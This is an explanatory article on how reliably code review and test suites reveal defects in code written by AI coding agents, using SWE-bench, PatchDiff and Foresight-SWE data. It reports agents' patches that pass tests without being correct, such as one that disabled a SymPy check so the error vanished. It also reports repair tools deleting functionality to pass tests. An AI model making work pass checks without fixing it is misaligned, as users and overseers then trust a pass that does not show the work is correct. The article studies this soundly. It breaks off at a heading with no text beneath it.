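# How reliably code reading and test results reveal defects in AI-written software

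## What are the two ways of checking code that an AI system wrote?

Programmers usually check code in two ways. They can read it and work out what it will do, or they can run it on some input and compare the output with the expected result. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces organised code reading to 1976, when Fagan at IBM set out a staged procedure for inspecting a colleague's code.

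Code reading and testing were both developed to check code that people wrote. A growing share of new code now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat this until they report that a programming task is done. The person who asked for the work can still use the same two checks. How useful they are depends on how many faults each one finds and whether they find the same ones.

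### From request to merge

Suppose an archive wants its catalogue program to reject impossible dates, so the program must know which years had a 29 February. A staff member describes this in an issue, which is a ticket for a bug or a wanted feature, on GitHub, a website where software projects keep and discuss their code. They then assign the issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent. The agent receives the issue's title, description and any comments posted by then, but GitHub warns that it does not receive later comments. Apart from this short text, the agent has only the existing code and any standing instructions to work from.

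The agent works in its own temporary environment, where it edits files and can run the project's automated tests. When it finishes, it opens a pull request and asks the person to review it. A pull request submits a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code, for review before it enters the project's main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the page the person sees. The "Files changed" tab lists the added and removed lines. The "Checks" tab shows the results of automated tests and similar validations, with green for a pass and red for a failure. A box at the bottom shows whether anything still prevents the patch from being merged into the main code.

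The person can read the changed lines and accept them, reject them or ask for corrections, which programmers call code review. They can also look at the colour that shows whether the tests passed. The page doesn't require them to read the code unless the project has made review compulsory. The agent cannot push its work straight into the main code, so somebody has to accept it, and GitHub makes the user responsible for reviewing and validating it. GitHub also warns that the code may look valid but fail to reflect what the developer intended.

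The colour summarises only the checks that the project has set up. GitHub notes that a skipped job also reports "Success", so a green mark can appear beside a test that never ran.

### Terms

The specification is what the software must do, whether written down or just understood. In the archive's case, it consists of a few sentences in the issue and the unwritten rules of the calendar. A defect is a fault in the code that makes it violate the specification for some input or situation. An ugly variable name is a matter of style, not a defect. Code review addresses both defects and style, and Monperrus adds that it also spreads knowledge among colleagues and keeps the team aware of changes. A reviewer's comments can therefore be useful even if none of them identifies a defect.

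A test suite is a set of automated checks. Each check runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The oracle is whatever determines whether a result is correct. It is usually a value that somebody typed into the test, and that person may have been mistaken or may have had something else in mind.

Tests can pass wrong code (a false pass) or fail correct code (a false rejection). The Decoder describes a false rejection from a set of tasks for coding agents. The task description called for a single space, but the test, which the agent could not see, checked for two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

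Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of the defects present that the check finds, and precision is the share of the reported defects that are real. If a patch contains ten defects and a reviewer reports eight defects, only four of them real, the detection rate is 40 percent (4/10) and the precision is 50 percent (4/8). Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can examine the eight reports. The detection rate is harder to measure, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many defects the code contains. Researchers therefore plant a known number of defects, called seeded defects. To find out whether code is wrong at all, they often use held-out tests, which the author of the code, human or AI, never sees.

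### Two small functions

For the archive's dates, the agent might deliver this function in Python, a common programming language:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, so the function returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. Suppose the test suite covers 2023, for which the expected answer is no, and 2024 and 2000, for which it is yes. The function gets all three right, so the tests pass.

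The function is wrong for 1900. In the Gregorian calendar, a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The test suite includes a century year, but one for which the four-year rule gives the right answer. A reader who knows the century rule can see without running the code that the function is wrong for 1900, and also for 1700, 1800 and 2100. A reader who only remembers "every four years" will approve the function, and writing a test for 1900 would not help them because they would enter the wrong expected answer.

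The other function works out a 5 percent fee for an invoice, in whole cents. The specification is that half a cent goes up.

```python
def fee(price_in_cents):
    return round(price_in_cents * 5 / 100)
```

The fee on a price of 50 cents is 2.5 cents, which should become 3, but Python's `round()` returns 2 because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. Real Python's *round()* calls the results of this rule potentially counterintuitive. Many experienced programmers have reason to expect 3. Rosenberg (2014), in *Rounding half to even*, confirmed that the older Python 2.7 rounded halves up, and a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior* showed that JavaScript still gives 3. A reader with that background passes over the line because "round" seems to need no looking up, but one test with a price of 50 cents exposes the defect.

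But a test reveals the defect only if the two rules round its fee differently. Under either rule, the fee on a 30-cent price rounds from 1.5 to 2, and the fee on a 70-cent price rounds from 3.5 to 4. Someone who thought to test a fee ending in a half could still pick one of these prices, and the test would pass despite the defect.

The invoice case also shows why a defect is always relative to a specification. Python itself is not at fault. When someone asked about rounding halves on Python's bug tracker, the developer serhiy.storchaka (2018) quoted the official documentation and answered, "It works as documented." The same line of code would be correct in a program whose specification asked for rounding halves to the nearest even number.

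Reading can cover all of the code, and so every input it might receive, but it finds only the defects that the reader knows enough to recognise. A test runs the code, including any built-in functions, so the result does not depend on what anyone believes a function such as `round()` does. But it covers only the inputs that somebody chose. To find a defect, a tester does not need to know how the code works, but must know the right answer and try an input for which the code gives a wrong one. Working out how much a series of passed tests reveals about untried inputs requires statistics.

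### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Researchers who compare coding agents have thousands of patches to judge, too many to read carefully, so they mostly rely on tests. The best-known procedure is *SWE-bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. They then ran the pull request's tests on the old code, once without the human developer's fix and once with it, and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. After all the filtering, 2,294 tasks remained.

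An agent that attempts a task gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will decide the matter. Once it has produced a patch, the grading program restores the old code, adds the human developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Two groups have to pass:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. They check whether the problem in the issue has gone.
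- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

A task counts as unsolved if any test in either group fails or is missing from the results, and nobody reads the patch. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so typically only one test checks whether the agent resolved the issue.

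OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task. A user of SymPy, a library for algebra, reported that a function crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that text and checks that it returns the right expression. This is a fair test of the complaint, but it uses only one input, so a patch that fixed the crash only for that expression would pass it.

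Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a similar real case from another SymPy issue, in which the program failed to create a point in the plane and wrongly reported that its coordinates were imaginary. The human developer repaired the faulty check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch switched the check off in the mode where the user had met the error. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues exposed this false pass with one new test, which tried to create such a point. Comparing the two patches by eye had not been enough, because the lines that explained the fault were elsewhere in the library, where someone reading only the "Files changed" tab would not see them. The tests were weak partly because SWE-bench runs only the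 test files that the original pull request modified, so it can miss damage in areas that other test files cover.

False rejections come from the same source, tests that a developer wrote to accompany one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, in which the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks but missed this one. It also passed a second screening, in which OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review the tasks and drew SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500, from those that none of them had marked as seriously flawed.

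SWE-bench scores go out of date quickly. The best model in the 2023 paper solved 1.96 percent of the tasks, while by February 2026 the top score on the Verified set was 80.9 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting that score the same month and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks were broken. Some failed correct code, and others could pass incomplete fixes. Newer benchmarks still use the same grading method. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, lists SWE-bench descendants for other programming languages, for issues that include images and for longer pieces of work. Researchers have separately measured how often wrong patches pass such tests.

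### Who accepts the code

A person who writes code by hand has to work out what each line is for, and a reviewer is then the second person to do so. When an agent writes the code, no person has done this before the review. The person who accepts the agent's pull request did not write it and may never have understood it, yet GitHub lists whoever started the task as co-author of the agent's changes.

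This is now normal at some companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding agent, Claude Code, posted that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by AI, according to Fortune (2026). Shipping 27 pull requests in a ten-hour day would leave about 22 minutes to request and check each one.

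Some developers ship AI-written code without reading it. In *Anthropic's Code with Claude showed off coding's future*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2026) describes a session at which almost half of a packed room had their hands up. When the speaker asked who had shipped a pull request written entirely by Claude without reading the code, most of those hands stayed up. This shows that the practice exists, but it is weak evidence of how common it is, because an audience at an AI company's own event is unlikely to represent the profession.

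Monperrus thinks that reading code under these conditions is worth very little even when it happens. He argues that people approve the code because it looks correct, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. He concludes that other AI agents should do most of the reviewing, with people kept for high-risk changes, novel designs and cases where a named human must be legally accountable. His position paper reports no new measurements, and the claim about rubber-stamping needs evidence from experiments on reviewers. If he is right, a project that uses both checks effectively has only one, since a reader who approves code because the tests passed adds nothing to what the tests already found.

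## What does a passing test suite prove?

Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A reviewer who approves code solely because its tests passed therefore can't be sure that it has no bugs.

Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers, which are whole numbers of up to 27 binary digits. There are about 18 quadrillion possible pairs. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who does not look inside the circuit can therefore try only a sample, and whole classes of critical inputs may stay untested. A machine that checked a billion products a second could test every pair in about seven months, but it would need about 10^22 years to do the same for 64-bit integers, a common size today.

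*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's remark has an exception when there are few enough inputs to test them all. Suppose the archive's catalogue accepts only years from 1583, the first full year of the Gregorian calendar, to 2100. Then 518 tests cover every possible input to `is_leap`, and if the expected answers are right, passing them all proves that the function is correct for that range. The remark rules out certainty about inputs that nobody tried, but it leaves open whether many passes can make a failure on those inputs improbable.

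### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long unbroken run of passes would be a surprise. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

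(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n once n, the number of passes, is fairly large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 passes the limit is 0.99 percent, which supports the claim that the software fails on at most 1 percent of inputs. With ten passes the limit is 26 percent. With one pass it is 95 percent, and the median SWE-bench task has only one test for whether the agent resolved the issue.

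The 95 percent describes the reliability of the test method. If the true failure rate were above 1 percent, fewer than one in twenty series of 300 tests would pass completely. The chance that this particular program meets the target is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how good its author's programs usually are.

A program can satisfy the bound and still contain a defect. Suppose 0.5 percent of the years in the archive's records are 1700, 1800 or 1900. The faulty `is_leap` fails on those years, and 300 random tests would miss the defect 22 percent of the time. The conclusion that the function fails on at most 1 percent of inputs would be true, but the function would still be wrong for 1900. The bound holds only for the mix of inputs the tester drew from, so the conclusion would stop being true if the archive later acquired a large collection from 1900.

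Safety-critical systems would require an impossible amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, roughly what designers of aircraft controls aim for. A system that meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

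They also considered whether a record of finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. In the data they used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bug removals. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

The argument has limits. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day but can be tested much faster would need only 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest reliability. That is often enough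 for an invoice program. To support a claim of "at most one failure in 10,000", the program must pass about 30,000 random tests without a failure. A computer may run them in minutes, provided that the correct answer to each test is available.

### How likely is code that passes to be correct?

The bound concerns one program's failure rate. Someone who receives many patches usually wants to know something else: what share of those that pass are correct? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer from three quantities. Let c be the share of all submissions that are correct, t the share of correct code that passes, and f the false-pass rate, meaning the share of wrong code that passes. Then

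P(correct | pass) = c·t / (c·t + (1 − c)·f)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 submissions are correct, and that correct code passes the tests 95 percent of the time and wrong code passes 20 percent of the time. Then 570 correct submissions and 80 wrong ones pass, so about 88 percent of the 650 passing submissions are correct.

| Correct submissions | Correct code that passes | Wrong code that passes | Correct, given a pass |
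|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| 60% | 95% | 5% | 97% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 88% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% | 54% |

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which used tests to pick out good solutions, found that they sometimes pass incorrect code and sometimes reject correct code. False passes matter more here. Cutting their rate to 5 percent raises the probability that passing code is correct to about 97 percent, while eliminating false rejections hardly changes it. The last row shows that passing the same tests is much weaker evidence of correctness when most submissions are wrong.

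f depends on who wrote the code as well as on the test suite. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured f for 17 models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, using a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Among wrong programs, the share that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, to 31 percent for GPT-4o, a much stronger one from 2024. This is probably because a weak model makes gross mistakes that almost any test exposes, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes occur in unusual cases that a thin suite leaves out. All 17 models are now old, and the percentages will not carry over to current ones.

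*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false passes. Both findings can be true, because the paper measures the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right on 10 percent of its attempts and a strong one on 90 percent, and all correct code passes. Using Iyengar's lowest rate for the weak model and highest for the strong one, 88 percent of the weak model's passing code is correct, against 97 percent of the strong model's. The strong model does better because it makes far fewer errors, even though tests catch a smaller share of them.

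Retrying until a program passes does not make the passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose a system draws fresh attempts from a model, without feedback, and submits the first one that passes. In the example above, more attempts raise the chance that something passes towards 100 percent, but what passes is still correct only 88 percent of the time. On a hard task, where only 5 percent of attempts are correct and the other rates stay the same, the first pass is correct 20 percent of the time. Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect, with easy tasks solved within a few attempts and later passes more often false. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared.

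### What ordinary test suites do differently

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester draws inputs at random from real use. Programmers instead write tests to exercise a new feature or to reproduce a known defect (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*). A suite of 300 such tests may therefore be much better or much worse at finding defects than 300 random draws. For example, one test for the year 1900 exposes the leap-year defect, which tests for every year from 2001 to 2099 would miss.

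Stroebl and colleagues found a similar gap when they examined ten false passes by hand. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. The program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, which no test covered.

Passing tests are also weaker evidence when the tests are not independent of the code. A programmer who forgot the century rule when writing the function will also enter the wrong answer in a test for 1900. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how code and tests written by the same coding agent can likewise agree with each other while both depart from the specification. Adding tests from the same source does not correct such a misreading, so the 3/n bound does not apply to it.

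### The oracle problem

Every test needs an expected result, and software researchers call the difficulty of supplying one the oracle problem. The problem is easy to overlook with small functions, because a person can work out the fee on 50 cents in their head. For a weather model or a route planner, the only practical way to get the right answer may be to write another program, which may also have defects. The problem also makes random testing laborious, since 300 random inputs require 300 expected results.

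One shortcut is to run the new code and save its output as the expected result. Such a test will catch later changes in behaviour, but not defects that were there from the start. If somebody saved the output of `fee(50)`, the test would pass only if the function kept returning 2 cents, so correcting the rounding would make it fail.

Sion and April measured how often AI systems supply wrong expected results when they write tests for another agent's code. Between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the tests failed when run on a correct reference program. Most of these tests required something that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The software that ran the tests caused more errors. It called every test function without arguments, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April first counted as invalid. A failing test may therefore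 result from a fault in the testing rather than in the code.

### Why executed lines are a weak measure

Since nobody knows how many defects a test suite has missed, programmers often measure its coverage instead. Statement coverage is the share of the program's executable statements that the tests run. A low figure is much more informative than a high one, because a test cannot reveal a defect in code it never runs, but it can run faulty code without revealing the defect. For example, the body of the faulty `is_leap` is a single statement, so one test for 2024 gives 100 percent coverage.

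Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined coverage on five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. From each program's existing tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and more tests), for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of artificial faults it detected. Suites with higher coverage usually detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation fell to between low and moderate. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 when they counted faults in the whole program. Stricter kinds of coverage, which also require the tests to take each branch or try each combination of conditions,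 predicted fault detection no better.

Six years later, Holmes co-authored a reply with Chen and colleagues that criticises this design. Programmers write tests to reach some goal, and the number of tests follows from that goal. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Chen and colleagues instead took 231 real faults and added existing tests one at a time, keeping only those that increased coverage. The resulting suites found the faults more often than random selections of the same size. Coverage is therefore a sensible guide to where to add the next test, but neither study supports treating high coverage as evidence that the code is correct.

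### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a more demanding check of a suite, in which the program is damaged on purpose to see whether any tests fail. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If all tests pass, the mutant survives, and the programmer looks for an input that would expose the change.

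Take a correct version of the leap-year function, together with the earlier tests for 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes):

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

| Change | Effect on the three tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | 2023 becomes a leap year | killed |
| `400` becomes `300` | 2000 is no longer a leap year | killed |
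| `year % 100 != 0` becomes `True` | none | survives |
| `100` becomes `25` | none | survives |

The third mutant behaves exactly like the agent's faulty function. It survives because no test in the suite fails when the century rule is missing. A programmer who investigates will add a test for 1900, which kills the mutant. No test can kill the fourth mutant, because it gives the same answers as the original program for every year and is therefore called an equivalent mutant. The answers match because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100.

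The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. In this example, the new test raises it from two out of three to three out of three. Real programs yield far more mutants. The tool Inozemtseva and Holmes used made 30,779 for one of the five programs they studied. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so they counted a mutant as equivalent if the program's full test suite didn't kill it. For one program, they discarded 35 percent of the mutants this way, some of which may have been detectable.

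The method works less well on the function that the archive received, `return year % 4 == 0`. Changing `==` to `!=` produces a mutant that the test for 2023 kills. Changing `4` to `2` produces one that survives until somebody adds a test for an even year that is not a leap year, such as 2022. Neither change gives anyone a reason to test 1900, because the tool can't alter a century rule that is missing from the code. A suite can therefore kill every mutant while the program lacks something the specification requires.

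The evidence is better for faults in code that exists. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real faults, and this link was stronger than the link between statement coverage and real fault detection. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues got the best results by first choosing tests to increase coverage, then choosing tests to kill mutants once coverage could rise no further.

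### Methods that try more inputs

Mutation testing evaluates the tests a project already has. Other methods automatically generate new inputs, often thousands of them, and need an oracle that can check the outputs without a person entering every expected answer.

In property-based testing, the oracle is a property that the programmer says must hold for every input, and a tool searches for an input that violates it. How much this finds depends on the property. "No two consecutive years are both leap years" is true of the calendar, but the faulty function also satisfies it, so the test would pass. "Any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years" exposes the defect immediately, because the faulty function counts 100. Only someone who already knows about the century rule is likely to write that property.

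Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference, so each program serves as the oracle for the other. The faulty leap-year function differs from `calendar.isleap`, in Python's standard library, on three years in every 400. Comparing the two on 1,000 years drawn uniformly at random would reveal the defect more than 99.9 percent of the time. For the invoice fee, a JavaScript version that used JavaScript's built-in rounding would give a different result from the Python version at 50 cents. When results differ, somebody must decide which program is right. Wang and colleagues' tool PatchDiff uses this approach to compare agents' patches with the human developers' fixes.

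Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because different programmers make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, feeds a program large amounts of random or deliberately malformed input. Some fuzzers generate inputs without tracking which code they reach, while coverage-guided ones such as AFL++ keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. The oracle checks only that the program doesn't crash, corrupt its memory or hang. This requires no knowledge of the specification, so fuzzing is easy to apply to almost any program, but a fuzzer could run the faulty `is_leap` on every year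 and report nothing. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used both kinds of fuzzing on AI-written versions of ten Linux utilities. To check whether the utilities gave the right output, they needed a separate set of tests, which their AI agents derived from each program's manual page.

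## How often is AI-written code wrong although it passes its tests?

Researchers found false passes before language models could write useful programs. Program-repair tools such as GenProg try many small edits to a faulty program and keep one that passes all the tests. Qi and colleagues re-examined such patches in 2015. Wang and colleagues, who summarise this history, report that most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. For example, a tool can stop a catalogue program from crashing on a malformed date by removing the lines that read dates. The tests will still pass unless one checks that the program can read a date. Martinez and colleagues judged 84 other passing patches by hand, also in 2015, and found only 11 correct.

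*EvalPlus* (Liu et al., 2023) added many automatically generated tests to two benchmarks, including HumanEval, in which language models write short functions from descriptions. The models' scores fell because some programs that had passed the original tests gave wrong answers on the new inputs.

Coding agents mostly change large existing programs, where the right answer is harder to define. One solution is differential testing, which runs the agent's version and the human developer's fix on the same inputs and uses the developer's results as the standard.

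### Comparing passing patches with the human fix

Wang and colleagues did this for 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Three agents wrote the patches, and each agent solved between 53 and 62 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. By early 2026 the best agents solved more than 80 percent, so the results describe older systems.

The researchers first ran the project's test files that SWE-bench leaves out. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the human fix passed, ignoring tests of conventions such as trailing spaces. By this measure, 68 patches, or 7.8 percent, were wrong. One of them changed how Django, a library for building websites, encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests SWE-bench runs but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's function for decoding that format could not read the result.

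A project's full test suite has gaps as well. To find defects that it misses, Wang and colleagues used PatchDiff, which works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. From this it selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how a test reaches the changed lines. The model has to work out how the patches differ and write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts.
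3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two rounds to repair it so that it passes with the human fix.
4. PatchDiff runs each surviving test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other, which removes most tests whose result depends on chance.

The SymPy patch that let a point have imaginary coordinates shows what such a test can reveal. SymPy can leave expressions unevaluated, and the user had hit the error in that mode. The faulty check used `im(a)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate `a`. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which Python counts as false. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an expression, which Python counts as true, so the program rejected every point, including those with real coordinates. The table shows what each version does with evaluation off.

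| Version | Rejects coordinate `a` if | Point (1, 2) | Point (i, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | `im(a)` counts as true | rejected, wrongly | rejected |
| Agent's patch | evaluation is on and `im(a)` counts as true | accepted | accepted, wrongly |
| Human fix | `im(a).is_zero` is `False` | accepted | rejected |

The two patches give the same result when tested with the point in the issue, (1, 2), but different results in PatchDiff's test, which used the point (i, 1).

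PatchDiff found at least one difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 percent). The project's full tests had missed most of these.

### When is different behaviour a defect?

A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct, because an issue rarely specifies every detail. In one issue, Matplotlib, a charting library, crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. Both the agent's patch and the human fix stopped the crash. When the figure was reloaded, its link to its drawing area still worked with the human fix but was empty with the agent's patch. The issue does not specify whether the link has to survive, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent's patch contains a defect.

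Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand, using the issue, the code and all the tests. They judged 22 certainly wrong (28.6 percent) and 4 certainly correct. They could not decide about the other 51, roughly two thirds of the sample.

Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else, as in the SymPy case. Six fixed only part of the problem. For example, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn crashed when one setting was a fraction between 0 and 1, and some fractions still caused an error after the agent's patch. Three made harmful unrelated changes, such as repeating a line so that a list contained duplicates. The last two contained plain coding errors in lines that no test ran.

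The overall estimate of 11 percent comes from extrapolating from the sample to all 877 patches. If 28.6 percent of the 260 differing patches are wrong, that is about 74 patches. Another 23 had failed the project's full tests although PatchDiff found no difference, for a total of 97. The 11 percent is closer to a minimum than a best guess because it treats every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give 31 percent. PatchDiff may also have missed differences, and with a sample of 77, the 28.6 percent is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

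Running every test in the project catches only some of the wrong patches, since 11 of the 22 had passed the full suite. Extrapolating as before gives about 37 wrong patches among the 809 that passed every test, or nearly 5 percent.

### Correct patches that fail

The 11 percent is the share of passing code that is wrong. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong code that passes, so calculating it also requires a count of the wrong code that the tests rejected. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 623 failed the tests. If all 623 were wrong, 97 of 720 wrong attempts passed, a false-pass rate of 13.5 percent. But if the tests wrongly rejected a quarter of the 623, the rate would be about 17 percent.

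OpenAI's audit of February 2026 suggests that false rejections are common among the hardest tasks. It covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, like the Pylint tests that import `get_annotation`. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. For example, a human pull request to SymPy had resolved three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

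This audit cannot show how common false passes are, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. A task with tests so weak that wrong patches always passed would have looked solved and been left out. The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, because nobody audited the other 362 in this way. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 percent of the full 500.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for both kinds of error. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 27.4 percent of the benchmark as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 34.1 percent of the benchmark as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent.

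An incomplete fix could pass the tests on only some of these broken tasks. The agent review found tests with too little coverage in 4.1 percent of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), while the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent (about 69 tasks). The audit did not count how many patches actually were incomplete. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed weak tests that agents passed easily.

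### Defects that surfaced after the merge

Another weakness of comparing a patch with the human fix is that the human fix may itself be wrong. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of such cases. It contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the second pull request repaired a defect that the first had introduced. The median gap between them was 88 days.

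One example comes from Pytest, a tool that finds and runs Python tests. A contributor changed how it recognises a virtual environment, which is a folder holding the packages installed for one project. The new version looked for a standard marker file. But conda, a widely used package manager, did not create that file, so Pytest began collecting tests from installed packages. The change had passed its tests and a review, and the problem was found 23 days after the merge.

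In the benchmark, an agent receives the first task and the code from before the human change. Patel and colleagues then run two sets of held-out tests, one for the stated task and one for the defect that people found later. Across eleven models, agents passed the first set in 60.7 percent of cases on average, but passed both sets in only 14.8 percent. About three quarters of the solutions that passed the first set failed the second. Claude Opus 5 passed both sets most often, in 24.5 percent of cases, and passed the first set in 77.8 percent.

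All eleven models failed a case that needed a one-line repair. The task was to swap two steps in a Python library that builds a class from a list of fields. The library had checked the order of the fields before calling a user-supplied function that could alter them. After the swap, the check read that function's output. Many of these functions returned a generator, which can be read only once, so nothing was left when the library tried to use the output after the check. Storing the values in a fixed sequence before the check would have avoided this.

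The models could usually repair such defects when someone pointed them out. Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of the defect and the code from just before the human repair. They fixed 91.2 percent of the cases, whereas in the original test the same five completed the task and avoided the defect in only 19.9 percent. Repairing one known defect is often a smaller job than making the original change, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, the gap suggests that the models mostly overlooked the problem.

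A general reminder to consider edge cases that the task might not mention helped some models. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score from 18.4 to 31.6 percent and lowered its score on the stated task by only two points. Both scores fell for Claude Sonnet 5.

These figures show that agents repeat most of the mistakes that had already escaped review and tests once. They do not show that agents are more careless than people, because Patel and colleagues selected only cases in which the original human change had passed review and tests with the defect in it. The human authors would therefore score zero on this benchmark. For the same reason, the figures do not imply that three quarters of all passing AI-written code contains a serious defect.

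The later tests may also reject some good solutions, since developers wrote them for one particular repair. The 91.2 percent figure reduces this concern, because it shows that agents can usually pass those tests. But a description of the defect can contain details that an agent could not have guessed.

### Code that works but is not secure

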